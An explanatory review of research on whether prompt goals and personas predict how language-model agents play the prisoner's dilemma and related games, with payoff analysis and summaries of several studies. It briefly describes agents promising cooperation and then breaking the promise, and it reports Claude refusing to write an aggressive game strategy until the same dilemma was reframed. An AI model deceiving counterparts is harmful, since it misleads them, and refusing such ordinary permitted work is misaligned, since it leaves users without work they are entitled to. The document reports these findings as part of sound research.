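# Do Stated Goals in a Prompt Predict How AI Agents Play Competitive Games?

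## What the question means and how it can be tested

AI agents built on large language models now choose moves in games, make offers in negotiations and set prices, often over many rounds and against other agents. The person or company that deploys such an agent (the operator) steers it mainly through a system prompt, the standing written instructions that the model receives before the interaction begins. The prompt usually contains a stated goal, the objective the agent should pursue, and may also give the agent a character to play. Operators hope these instructions will determine how the agent behaves, but experiments disagree on how far they do.

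Even a goal as simple as "maximise your score" allows several strategies. Suppose an operator gives this goal to an agent that will play the same opponent for an unknown number of rounds and can exchange messages with it. The agent might cooperate, since a satisfied opponent may cooperate in return. It might threaten to punish the opponent for any bad turn. Or it might promise to cooperate and then break the promise in a round where doing so raises its score. Game theorists call such messages cheap talk because sending them doesn't directly affect the score and they bind no one, so the rules allow an agent to lie. Which strategy earns the most depends on the opponent and the length of the game, and the prompt's stated goal specifies neither.

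*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) found that models given the same stated goal played differently. It entered models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in tournaments of a repeated cooperation game, with identical prompts that told them to maximise their total score. Google's Gemini models exploited cooperative opponents. OpenAI's models kept cooperating, with disastrous results against hostile opponents. Anthropic's Claude readily resumed cooperation after an opponent had exploited it. These were small models from 2023 to 2025, so the results are not a reliable guide to how the same companies' models play today.

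### Four influences on a move

The stated goal is only one of several things that affect an agent's moves, and a researcher who changes two of them at once cannot tell which one changed the agent's play. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), a study of whether gossip can sustain cooperation, gives every agent the same goal of being self-interested, rational and far-sighted. That goal includes no instruction to cooperate or pay attention to reputation, so something other than the stated goal must account for any cooperation that appears.

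A persona is a character, role or personality that the prompt assigns, such as "a ruthless trader". It may suggest a goal, but the operator can assign a different one, for example by asking a ruthless trader to maximise both sides' joint profit. Payoffs are what each player receives for a given combination of moves. They are part of the game, even if the operator copies them into the prompt. If an agent defects where defection earns the most points, that alone does not show that its persona had any effect.

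Finally, default play is how a model plays when the prompt assigns no persona or attitude. It comes from training rather than from the operator, and it can vary by task. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) tested three models without telling them what to value. The researchers inferred from the models' moves in three games that the models gave almost no weight to the partner's payoff. But when the same models made one-off choices about dividing money, they weighed the partner's payoff about equally with their own.

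The opponent and the framing of the game are not on this list, but they can outweigh the influences that are. Framing is the story or wording in which a researcher presents a game while leaving the payoffs unchanged. In their survey *AI Agent Behavioral Science*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025) argue that an agent's behaviour arises from the model together with its role, incentives, surroundings and peers, and that researchers must therefore observe it in context. This is more a research programme than a finding, but it is a fair reason to avoid inferring an agent's disposition from its prompt alone.

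### When an order to win is enough

In a zero-sum game, such as two-player chess or poker, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. The players have nothing to cooperate about, and neither has reason to trust what the other announces, so an agent told to win doesn't also need to be told whether to be generous. It still needs skill, and in poker it must choose between a safe style and a riskier one that exploits a weak opponent.

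Most situations where people would deploy an agent are mixed-motive games, in which the players' interests partly conflict and partly coincide. For example, a buyer and a seller disagree about the price, but both prefer a deal to no deal. In such a game, "win" can mean at least two things: earning as much as possible, or earning more than the other side. These goals can require opposite behavior.

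The prisoner's dilemma is the standard small example. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* requires only that the four payoffs be in strictly descending order: the temptation to defect alone, the reward for mutual cooperation, the punishment for mutual defection, and the "sucker" payoff for cooperating alone. The customary numbers, which Payne and Alloui-Cros also used, are 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each cell below gives the first player's payoff and then the second's.

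| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| First player defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other player does: 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. But two defectors get only 1 each, while two cooperators get 3 each. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only combination of moves from which no player gains by changing only its own move. Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, write the equilibrium condition as pᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≥ pᵢ(s′ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) for every player i and every alternative move s′ᵢ, where pᵢ is player i's payoff and s₋ᵢ is the other players' moves.

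So in a single round, the goal "maximise your score" determines which move is correct. An agent that cooperates there is either pursuing something besides its score or making a mistake.

Repeating the game can change this, but if both players know the number of rounds, then by a well-known argument both should still defect in every round. The last round is a single game, so both defect in it. Cooperation in the round before then can't be rewarded, so both defect there too, and so on back to the first round. People mostly don't play this way until the last few rounds. To avoid a known last round, researchers often let the game continue after each round with some probability p.

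Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Against it, a player who defects once and then returns to cooperation gains 2 points immediately (5 instead of 3) but loses 3 in the next round (0 instead of 3), if there is one. The defection raises the player's expected score only if 2 is more than 3p, where p is the chance of another round, so p must be below 2/3. Defecting in every round beats steady cooperation only if p is below 1/2. Above 2/3, a player who cares only about its own score does best to cooperate in every round. In Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments, the chance that a match would end after any given round was 10, 25 or 75 per cent. Ignoring a cap of 30 rounds, a perfectly selfish agent facing tit-for-tat should cooperate at 10 and 25 per cent and open with a defection at 75.

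The two meanings of "win", outscoring the opponent and earning many points, also favor different strategies here. Over ten rounds against tit-for-tat, a player that always defects outscores it 14 to 9. A player that always cooperates ties, 30 to 30, but earns more than twice as many points as the defector.

Tit-for-tat is only one possible opponent. The folk theorem in game theory implies that if players care enough about future rounds, the repeated game has equilibria with any proportion of mutual cooperation, from none of the rounds to all of them. Even a perfect maximiser that knows all the payoffs could therefore play very differently depending on what it expects from the other player. A stated goal alone is unlikely to determine how a language model plays, since even the goal and the payoffs together don't determine how an ideal player would.

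### Why conduct does not reveal a goal

A goal does not determine how an agent plays, and watching the agent play can reveal its strategy without revealing its goal. An agent's revealed strategy is the rule that best describes its play, regardless of what it was told or what it says about itself. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), for instance, studies how well machine learning can classify agents' behavioural intentions in repeated dilemmas. But a selfish player and a kind one may both cooperate with a tit-for-tat opponent for a hundred rounds, leaving identical records despite their different goals.

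Economists have an old method for the second half. They distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which an observer infers from choices. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) carries the distinction over to language models by comparing the principles a model expresses in response to general prompts with its choices in concrete cases. To infer a preference from play in a game, the observer needs a formula for what the player might value. A simple one is

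utility = own payoff + α × other's payoff.

A purely selfish player has α = 0. A player with α = 1 counts the other player's points as heavily as its own, and one with α = −1 cares only about the margin of victory.

Under the formula, cooperating with a cooperator in a single-round prisoner's dilemma is worth 3 + 3α and defecting is worth 5 + 0α, so cooperation is at least as good when 3α ≥ 2, or α ≥ 2/3. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 0 + 5α and defecting is worth 1 + α, so cooperation is at least as good when 4α ≥ 1, or α ≥ 1/4. Cooperating with a defector takes less concern for the other player because it sacrifices 1 point instead of 2 and gives the other player 4 extra points instead of 3.

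This makes it hard to infer a player's motives from its moves. A player with α = 1/2 values the other's payoff half as much as its own. It should cooperate with a defector and defect against a cooperator. If it doesn't know what the other will do, it should cooperate only when it thinks the chance that the other will cooperate is at most 2/3. A single defection might therefore come from a player that doesn't care about the other's payoff, or from one that cares moderately and expected the other to cooperate.

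The formula also explains why an order to win determines more of how a player should act in a zero-sum game. The opponent's payoff is then minus the player's own, so the utility becomes (1 − α) × own payoff. For any α below 1, this ranks outcomes in the same order as the player's own payoff. Concern for the opponent therefore doesn't change what the player should do, as long as the player gives the opponent's payoff less weight than its own.

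(Other scales are in use. Apt and Schäfer add a multiple of everyone's total payoff, including the player's own; on their measure the threshold of 2/3 becomes 2. Abels and colleagues give the partner a share of a fixed total weight, which turns 2/3 into 0.4 and 1/4 into 0.2. The threshold is the same in each case, but nobody should compare such numbers between papers without converting them.)

The figure 2/3 has now appeared twice, first as the probability of another round at which a selfish player does best to cooperate with tit-for-tat, and then as the concern for others at which a player cooperates with a cooperator in a single round. The two figures match because in both cases the player gives up 2 points to prevent a loss of 3. In the repeated game the player itself would bear that loss, with probability p, while in the single round the other player would bear it and the player weights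 it by α. Patience and kindness can therefore each lead a player to give up the same 2 points and cooperate.

The same behaviour can result from many possible goals, which is known as the identification problem. Abels and colleagues describe this problem for language models. Cooperation may reflect concern for the other player, a calculation that the other will reciprocate, or a mistaken belief about how the other will play, while apparent selfishness may come from poor planning.

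Experiments with people show that this problem arises in practice. In *Who Cooperates in Repeated Games* (Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand, 2014), 278 people, mainly students around Boston, played a repeated prisoner's dilemma of uncertain length in which the computer sometimes reversed a move. Afterwards they each divided a small sum between themselves and a stranger who could do nothing in return. The people who gave more also cooperated more in only one version of the game, where cooperation brought so little that constant defection was the only equilibrium. In the versions where self-interest could support cooperation, generosity did not predict it, and selfish people were if anything slightly less likely to defect throughout. An observer who assumed that the cooperators in those versions were altruists would have been wrong about many of them, though language models may behave differently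 from students.

More data of the same kind does not help. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) defines a preference model as identifiable if unlimited data generated by it would be enough to recover its parameters. A million single rounds against known cooperators would show only whether α lies above or below 2/3. Other games, with other thresholds, would narrow the range. But *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that when an agent's rationality is unknown, its behaviour does not divide uniquely into a goal and a method of planning, even if we prefer simple explanations. A chess player who wants to lose and plans perfectly makes the same moves as one who wants to win but always picks the worst move. To choose between these explanations, an observer has to assume something about how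 the player plans. Abels and colleagues do this by allowing for specific kinds of error, such as short-sighted planning and a habit of repeating the last move, but they concede that their estimates still do not uniquely separate preferences from decision-making.

Identifying an agent's "true" goal matters less to an operator than it may seem, because an operator mostly needs to know what the agent will do. It becomes important when someone interprets an experiment. Cooperation under a selfish prompt can show that the prompt failed only if a selfish player would have defected in that game. An informative experiment therefore uses games in which competing goals call for different moves.

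### Three tests

Suppose, then, that someone claims that a stated goal or persona reliably determines how an agent plays. The claim should pass three tests.

1. Direction: play moves the way the words state.
2. Size: the effect is large beside the effects of changing the model, the wording or the opponent.
3. Transfer: the prompt predicts play in games in which nobody has yet observed the agent.

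The basic test of whether a stated goal moves play in the expected direction is to change the prompt, hold the game fixed and compare the play. Researchers must work out the expected direction beforehand, because it depends on the game. A selfish instruction should lower cooperation in a single prisoner's dilemma, but not in a long repeated game against tit-for-tat, where defecting would lower the agent's own score. An agent that began defecting there after being told to maximise its score would be following the instruction's tone at the expense of its content. If a model already defects in every round without a persona, a ruthless persona cannot make it defect more, so a lack of change means little. In suitable games, the test is not hard to pass. Abels and colleagues found that instructions to value only one's own payoff or only the partner's led to clearly different play, with estimated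 weights on the partner of about 0.05 and 0.93 respectively, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Whether a stated goal has a large effect depends on how that effect compares with those of the model and the wording. Suppose a friendly prompt raises an agent's cooperation from 40 to 55 per cent of rounds. If switching models under the same prompt changes the rate by 50 points, and paraphrasing the prompt changes it by 20, then the model and the exact wording are more useful for forecasting the agent's play than whether the prompt was friendly. In Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments, models given the same goal played in three different styles. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) uses a standard psychology task to measure how much weight models give to others' payoffs. The result shifted with the type of prompt and showed signs of depending on the order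 of the answer options. Abels and colleagues used a single wording for each persona, so their experiment cannot show whether the persona or the phrasing produced the effect.

Transfer is the most demanding of the three and the closest to what an operator needs, because the operator writes the prompt before knowing what situations the agent will meet. It also tests whether the prompt has produced a strategic disposition, meaning a stable tendency to cooperate, exploit, retaliate, bluff or keep agreements across situations, rather than a habit confined to one game. Testing a prompt in only one game can overstate how well the agent will follow it in others. For one persona, Abels and colleagues told their models to care only about environmental outcomes. The weight they inferred from play, where 1 would be full compliance, was 0.99 in a game about averting a collective loss, 0.88 in one about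 contributing to a public good and 0.42 in one about drawing on a shared resource.

The same researchers also compared two ways of forecasting an agent's moves in a game. The first assumed that the agent would act optimally on the persona's intended priorities. The second ignored the prompt and used a model fitted to the agent's moves in a different game. The second method predicted the agent's actual move more often in most comparisons, and about as often in the rest. Some of the first method's disadvantage must come from assuming optimal play, which no real agent achieves. But the researchers also dropped that assumption in a test within a single game, where they estimated the agent's errors from its play. Predictions were still better when they let the priorities differ from the instructions than when they kept the priorities as instructed.

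## Selfish and altruistic roles in the prisoner's dilemma

Testing how a role affects play requires a record of how models play without one. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, collected such a record for five models from 2022 and 2023: OpenAI's GPT-4, text-davinci-003 and text-davinci-002, Anthropic's Claude 2 and Meta's Llama 2. The models played 1,224 ten-round games, each with two players and two possible moves. The prompt contained the payoffs, the number of rounds, the history so far and a request for a move. It assigned no character and, in the main runs, included no instruction to earn as many points as possible.

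### Play without a role

In the prisoner's dilemma that the researchers examined most closely, each player got 8 points if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 10 and the cooperator got 0. The models played against each other and against three scripted partners. One partner always cooperated, one always defected, and one defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine.

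Llama 2 and text-davinci-002 cooperated in every round with every partner, even the one that always defected. Claude 2 defected in 80 or 90 per cent of rounds against every partner. This left little room for an altruistic role to increase cooperation in the first two models, or for a selfish role to reduce it in Claude 2.

GPT-4 always cooperated with the partner that always cooperated, but when another partner defected once, GPT-4 never cooperated with it again. Game theorists call this strategy grim trigger. Because the partner went on cooperating after its one defection, GPT-4 scored 90 points, compared with 72 for a model that kept cooperating.

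Akata and colleagues describe this play as unforgiving and selfish. "Unforgiving" fits better than "selfish", because a selfish player would defect in the tenth and last round, and GPT-4 did not do so against the constant cooperator. In further tests, GPT-4 did not change its play in the last round or when the researchers varied the probability that the game would continue.

The researchers then varied the prompt by reordering and renaming the options, replacing points with dollars or coins, and adding a cover story or explicit goals. GPT-4 still did not forgive in all but two versions, both of which paid in coins. It did return to cooperation when told that the other player can make mistakes, which is information about the partner rather than a goal or an attitude.

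In a second game, the Battle of the Sexes, GPT-4's inflexible play lowered its own score. Two players want to choose the same event but have different favourites. They score 10 and 7 points if they meet at one event, 7 and 10 if they meet at the other, and nothing if they choose different events. Against a partner that alternated between the events, GPT-4 chose its own favourite every time and scored 50 points, when taking turns would have scored 85. It could correctly predict the partner's alternation from the fifth round but didn't act on the prediction. When the researchers asked it for a prediction before each move, GPT-4 began to alternate too.

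### Five roles for GPT-3.5

In *The machine psychology of cooperation*, Phelps and Russell (2025) tested how roles affected three versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, released in March, June and November 2023. The results are now dated, but the design is still useful because it included three texts for each of five roles, which separates a role from any one way of wording it. The competitive texts described a ruthless equities trader, an athlete who wants to win at any cost and an entrepreneur who sees every interaction as a chance to outperform rivals. The altruistic texts described a selfless philanthropist, a compassionate social worker and a devoted environmentalist. The control texts were "You are a participant in a psychology experiment", "You are a helpful assistant" and a blank text.

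After the role came the rules, which were the same for everyone. They included the sentence "The object is to earn as much money as possible" and an instruction to make decisions consistent with the role. Even the selfless philanthropist therefore had a money-making goal. Phelps and Russell accepted this contradiction so that any difference in play would come from the role. In the terms of the previous section, they held the stated goal fixed and varied the persona. (They put both in an ordinary user message and left the system prompt empty.)

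Each agent played six rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 7, 5, 3 and 0 dollars, and knew the number of rounds. It met four scripted partners. One always cooperated, one always defected, and two played tit-for-tat, one opening with cooperation and the other with defection. Agents also played the dictator game, in which one player decides how much of a sum to give to another, who must accept it. They could give 0 to 4 dollars. Since the recipient can't reward or punish the giver, an agent that follows the stated goal of earning money for itself should give nothing.

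Phelps and Russell also varied the formatting, drawing 30 random combinations of details for each of the 15 role texts. These details included capitalization, the labels of the two moves, the order in which the prompt listed them and whether it requested an explanation. They counted each pairing of role text and formatting as one participant, for a total of 450. Every participant played each partner three times with each version of GPT-3.5 at each of two temperatures (temperature controls the randomness of a model's output). That makes 72 games per participant and 32,400 in all.

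Their statistical model estimates p, the probability that an agent cooperates in a round. Leaving out a small term for temperature, it is

log(p / (1 − p)) = effect of role, partner and GPT version + u.

The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds of cooperating. The term u belongs to one participant and stays the same in all its games, so it absorbs whatever the particular role text and formatting do beyond the role itself. (A separate ordinal model covers the dictator game, because nearly all gifts there were either nothing or 2 dollars.)

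The averages came out in the order that the words suggest: altruistic ≥ cooperative > control > selfish ≥ competitive.

| Role | Mean share of cooperative moves, prisoner's dilemma | Standard deviation | Mean share given, dictator game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Cooperative | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Control | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Selfish | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.05 |
| Competitive | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.03 |

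Phelps and Russell found clear support for three of the ten hypotheses they had written down, partial support for four and no support for the other three. The three with clear support were that cooperative agents cooperated more than selfish and competitive ones, that agents cooperated more in the repeated game than in the one-off game, and that cooperative agents cooperated more with partners that opened with cooperation. The claim about repetition is weaker than it sounds because it compares the share of cooperative moves in one game with the share of money given away in another, so the two figures differ in much more than repetition.

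The roles affected cooperation in the expected order, but participants also varied widely. The model estimates this variation, u, to have a standard deviation of about 0.99 on the log-odds scale, so a participant one standard deviation above the average has 2.7 times the average odds of cooperating. If the average participant cooperates half the time, a participant one standard deviation above cooperates 73 per cent of the time, and one standard deviation below, 27 per cent. By comparison, with the June version and the tit-for-tat partner that opened by defecting, the competitive role multiplied the odds of cooperation by 0.44 relative to the control, and the altruistic role multiplied them by 1.53. Rewording and reformatting a role could therefore matter about as much as replacing a neutral role with a competitive one.

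The results are open to some doubt because the analysis leaves out games in which GPT-3.5 refused to play or gave an invalid answer, and nobody knows how those agents would have played. These games make up about 14 per cent of the competitive group's games and 15 per cent of the control group's, but only 4 per cent of the cooperative group's.

### Roles that did not adapt to the partner

A competent selfish player must treat different partners differently, and the order of the averages does not show whether an agent did so. Such a player should defect throughout against a constant cooperator, which earns 42 dollars. Against tit-for-tat, it should cooperate for five rounds and defect only in the last. If the partner opens with cooperation, this earns 32 dollars, whereas constant defection earns 22.

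The 2023 preprint of *Investigating Emergent Goal-Like Behaviour in Large Language Models Using Experimental Economics* found almost the reverse. Selfish and competitive agents almost never cooperated with the constant cooperator or with the tit-for-tat player that opened with cooperation. Yet they cooperated in nearly 30 per cent of rounds with the constant defector, against whom every cooperative move costs money and gains nothing. Altruistic agents cooperated about 90 per cent of the time with everyone. The roles shifted average cooperation rates strongly in the right direction (0.15 for selfish agents and 0.90 for altruistic ones), but the selfish agents' moves made little sense for a selfish player.

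The backward pattern disappeared in the 2025 experiment. With the March and June versions, selfish agents cooperated more with the partners that opened with cooperation than with the other two. Phelps and Russell counted this as a failed prediction because they had expected selfish agents to defect whatever the partner did. But with a tit-for-tat partner, cooperating more is closer to self-interest than always defecting. The November version showed no reliable difference between partners, which was closer to the prediction but worse for a selfish agent. Self-interest doesn't fully explain the earlier versions, since their selfish agents also cooperated more with the constant cooperator, which cost them money. The preprint used different role texts, written by GPT-4, and did not vary the formatting in the same way, so it's impossible to tell which change reversed the pattern.

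In all fifteen combinations of role and version, the difference between how agents treated the constant defector and how they treated the tit-for-tat partner that opened with defection was too small to distinguish from chance. An agent can easily tell the two apart by cooperating once, because tit-for-tat cooperates in the next round and the constant defector never does. Phelps and Russell had expected at least the cooperative agents to notice this.

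The three versions also differed in how altruistic agents treated a partner that exploited them. With the November version, altruistic agents cooperated at least 75 per cent of the time with every partner. With the June version, their odds of cooperating with the constant defector were about a sixth of their odds with the friendlier tit-for-tat player. Phelps and Russell suggest that further training on human feedback improved the model's grasp of altruism. Three releases are weak evidence for that, and they don't show a steady trend. The March version's altruistic agents were less sensitive to the partner than June's, and their odds of cooperating with the defector were a little under half their odds with the tit-for-tat player.

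The control group played much like the cooperative group, which suggests that conditional cooperation was GPT-3.5's default. But play varied widely between the three control texts. In the preprint, the control group cooperated in an average of 57 per cent of rounds with the friendlier tit-for-tat partner, with rates of 92 per cent for one text and 43 and 38 per cent for the other two.

### Personality scores in place of roles

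A role such as "ruthless trader" combines a job, a motive and a manner. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in Large Language Model agents*, Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these using the Big Five, a standard measure of openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They tested GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5, first giving each model a 44-item personality questionnaire twenty times. All three scored about 4.2 or 4.3 out of 5 for agreeableness, compared with a human average of 3.7.

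The models then played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 from the previous section and a prompt to get as many points as possible in the long run. They played 100 games in each condition against five scripted opponents. The prompt included either no personality, the model's own measured personality scores, or those scores with one of the five changed to 1 or 5. The table below shows the total a player earns by always making the same move. The last column shows the most a player could earn if it knew the opponent's rule. Figures for the random opponent are averages.

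| Opponent | Always cooperate | Always defect | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 30 | 50 | 50 |
| Always defects | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Moves at random | 15 | 30 | 30 |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 14 | 32 |
| Grim trigger | 30 | 14 | 32 |

Agreeableness had by far the strongest effect in every model. When the researchers set it to 1, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never cooperated with any opponent. Against either tit-for-tat or grim trigger, this earned 14 points out of an available 32, even though the prompt still asked for the highest score. The persona overrode the stated goal and, at least in one game, controlled play as completely as any prompt could.

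The prompt expressed each trait score as a sentence. The sentence for an agreeableness score of 1 described the agent as "highly competitive and skeptical" and included an instruction to put self-interest first. The sentence for a score of 5 described it as highly cooperative and trusting. The sentences for the other four traits concerned matters such as solitude, planning, calm and curiosity, and none mentioned cooperation or self-interest. The experiment therefore comes close to comparing an instruction about how to play with four instructions about something else, so its results do not establish that agreeableness itself has a deep influence on how these models behave.

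The wording also helps explain why a score of 1 changed play so much more than a score of 5. The models' measured scores already produced the phrase "generally cooperative and trusting", so raising agreeableness to 5 only changed "generally" to "highly", while lowering it to 1 reversed the meaning.

A cooperative persona lowered the models' payoffs. When GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o received their own measured personality scores, they cooperated more with the constant defector and the random player and earned less. GPT-4o cooperated with these two opponents most when its agreeableness was set to 5, and that setting also gave it its lowest average payoff. GPT-5 was more selective and lost less to them, but it gave up points against tit-for-tat. Without a personality, it had often cooperated until the last round and then defected, which earns 32 points against tit-for-tat. With its own scores in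 the prompt, it cooperated with tit-for-tat nearly 100 per cent of the time, so it mostly gave up the 2 points gained by defecting in the last round. Sakai and colleagues ran GPT-5 at its lowest reasoning setting, and with more reasoning it might have followed the stated goal more closely.

*How steering an AI's personality changes the way it interacts with others* (Hedrih, 2026) is a news report on the journal version that Sakai and colleagues published in June 2026. It reports their conclusion that the models "did not exhibit clearly exploitative behavior", with safety training as a possible reason. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the zero cooperation in their January preprint, since an agent that defects ten times against a constant cooperator scores 50 points and leaves its partner with none. Perhaps the researchers mean a subtler kind of exploitation, such as building trust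 in order to betray it, but the partner's score is the same under either definition.

### Twenty personas in Split or Steal

In *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) used personas closer to those people write in practice. They gave their agents 20 short biographies, each with a name, an age and a past. For example, Pedro is a car salesman who always thinks of his own financial gain, and Catarina is a primary-school teacher who values keeping her word above all. Split or Steal is a prisoner's dilemma in which the players can talk, "Split" means cooperate and "Steal" means defect. In each of 15 rounds, the players exchanged a remark in Portuguese and then chose simultaneously, for payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

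Ministral 3, Phi-4, Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, all small open models, played the personas. Their partner was always OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, whose fixed prompt described how to converse but not how to choose. There was one session for each combination of 20 personas, four models and two temperatures, making 160 in total.

Both players split in about 74 per cent of the 2,400 rounds. In fewer than 11 per cent, one player split and the other stole, and in the remaining 15 per cent or so, both stole. Play depended heavily on the model. Phi-4 and Ministral split in every round of most sessions, at either temperature, even though a quarter of their personas were openly self-interested. The two Gemma models varied their play much more. Leon and colleagues acknowledge that the models' own tendencies limit how far anyone can isolate the effect of a persona.

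The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 rate each persona on the Big Five and sorted the personas into five groups. Prosocial and principled personas cooperated most consistently. The "analytical" personas stole from a splitting partner most often, ahead of the self-interested group. The analytical group has only two personas, a rational, detached woman and a man who loves risk, so a quirk in either would dominate its average. Neither biography mentions selfishness, so the result would be striking if it held up with more personas. The sorting is also questionable. Marta, who trains to win and always wants to be ahead, was placed in the principled group because she is disciplined, though Phelps and Russell would surely have called her competitive.

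The partner's friendliness made the personas even harder to tell apart. The researchers gave each session a strategy label, and any agent that split 15 times was labeled "Always Split". A tit-for-tat or grim-trigger player whose partner always split would get the same label, so the labels can't show whether the personas would have responded differently to a partner who stole. Leon and colleagues propose giving the partner fixed cooperative, reciprocal and competitive policies in future experiments, which would reveal such differences.

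### From an average to the next move

In Phelps and Russell's prisoner's dilemma, agents cooperated 52 per cent of the time, with the five roles weighted equally. An observer guessing a randomly chosen move would therefore be right 52 per cent of the time by always guessing "cooperate". An observer who also knew the role could guess "defect" for the selfish and competitive agents and would be right about 62 per cent of the time. Although the sample is very large and cooperation rates across the roles follow the expected order, knowing the role raises accuracy by only about ten percentage points.

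Agents with the same role differ systematically in how often they cooperate, depending on the partner, the version of the model and the wording. If they all cooperated with the same fixed probability in every round, chance alone would give their six-round averages a standard deviation of about 0.2. The observed standard deviation is 0.37 or more. A larger sample would make the estimate of each role's average more precise, but it would not reduce the variation between agents.

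A role sometimes predicts a single move well. In the dictator game, the smallest possible gift was a quarter of the money, and competitive agents gave 3 per cent on average. At most about one in seven can have given anything, so it is safe to predict that a competitive agent will give nothing. The game has no second round and no partner to react to, and the role and the stated goal both favour keeping the money. GPT-4o and GPT-5 with an agreeableness of 1 were even more predictable, because the persona stopped them from reacting to the partner.

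When agents react to their partners, the history of a game can predict their moves better than an average does. In Akata and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 defected in 41 per cent of rounds across eight kinds of partner. It never defected against four of them and defected in 70 to 90 per cent of rounds against the other four, so the average matches none of its games. Whether the partner had already defected would have been a far better predictor of GPT-4's next move.

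## Asking models to write cooperative or aggressive strategies

The experiments with roles recorded agents' moves, so observers had to guess the rule behind them. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) instead told each model to write a complete strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude.

### From an attitude to a program

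OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet each received an attitude and wrote a strategy in plain English. ChatGPT-4o then turned every strategy, including Claude's, into a short program that takes the history of the game and returns "cooperate" or "defect". Using one model to write all the programs kept differences in programming skill from affecting the comparison. The researchers checked the programs by hand, fixed bugs where the intention was clear and replaced the programs they couldn't fix.

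Every program then played every other for 1,000 rounds with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In some tournaments, each move also had a 10 per cent chance of being reversed, to imitate mistakes (researchers call this noise).

The prompt came in three formats. "Default" described the game and named the attitude. "Refine" added a step in which the model criticised its own strategy and rewrote it. "Prose" used no game theory terms and described a situation with the same incentives, such as a negotiation over trade rules, from which the model wrote a general strategy and then adapted it to the game. Each combination of model, format and attitude had 25 strategies, for a total of 450.

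One of the Prose situations was originally about academic scientists who could share their findings or hide them. Claude often refused to write an aggressive strategy for it. The refusals stopped when the researchers moved the same dilemma to commercial engineering.

### How well the strategies matched their labels

This table shows how often ChatGPT-4o's strategies cooperated, using the Default format without noise.

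| Attitude of the strategy | Against aggressive | Against cooperative | Against neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 30% | 26% | 28% |
| Cooperative | 37% | 100% | 99% |
| Neutral | 42% | 99% | 99% |

Asking models for aggressive strategies clearly made the strategies more aggressive. Asking for cooperative ones changed almost nothing, because neutral strategies already cooperated with anyone who cooperated with them. Cooperative and neutral strategies both mostly opened with cooperation and then played something close to tit-for-tat. Against aggressive opponents, cooperative strategies could have been much more generous than neutral ones, but they cooperated slightly less. Willis and colleagues suggest that the models either can't tell the two attitudes apart in this game or lean towards cooperation even when told to be neutral.

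Claude's aggressive strategies were harsher than ChatGPT-4o's. They cooperated in 15 per cent of rounds with cooperative opponents, 18 per cent with neutral ones and 21 per cent with each other. The last figure was higher partly because some of them tried cooperating after a long run of mutual defection. Claude's strategies also frequently compared their own running score with the opponent's, which ChatGPT-4o's did not. That comparison is better suited to outscoring the opponent than to earning points.

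All these figures are averages over 25 programs. The researchers do not guarantee that each aggressive program was more aggressive than each cooperative one.

### Which attitude earned more

The next table gives average points per round without noise.

| Model and format | Aggressive against aggressive | Cooperative against aggressive | Aggressive against cooperative | Cooperative against cooperative |
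|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o, Default | 1.81 | 1.55 | 2.09 | 3.00 |
| ChatGPT-4o, Refine | 2.20 | 2.53 | 2.57 | 2.99 |
| ChatGPT-4o, Prose | 1.65 | 2.08 | 2.29 | 2.82 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Default | 1.56 | 1.41 | 1.42 | 2.99 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Refine | 1.87 | 2.10 | 2.18 | 2.86 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Prose | 1.64 | 2.02 | 2.24 | 2.64 |

Against a cooperative opponent, cooperative strategies always scored higher than aggressive ones. Against an aggressive opponent, aggressive strategies scored higher under Default, while cooperative ones scored higher under Refine and Prose, for both models. ChatGPT-4o's aggressive strategies outscored their cooperative opponents in every format (2.09 to 1.55 under Default), but they scored lower than cooperative strategies did against the same opponents.

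Asking ChatGPT-4o to criticize its own strategies raised the payoff of its aggressive strategies against cooperative ones from 2.09 to 2.57, although the request didn't mention attitude. The researchers consider this potentially dangerous because it makes aggression more viable. But the strategies improved by cooperating more, so one could equally conclude that self-criticism had weakened the effect of the instruction to be aggressive.

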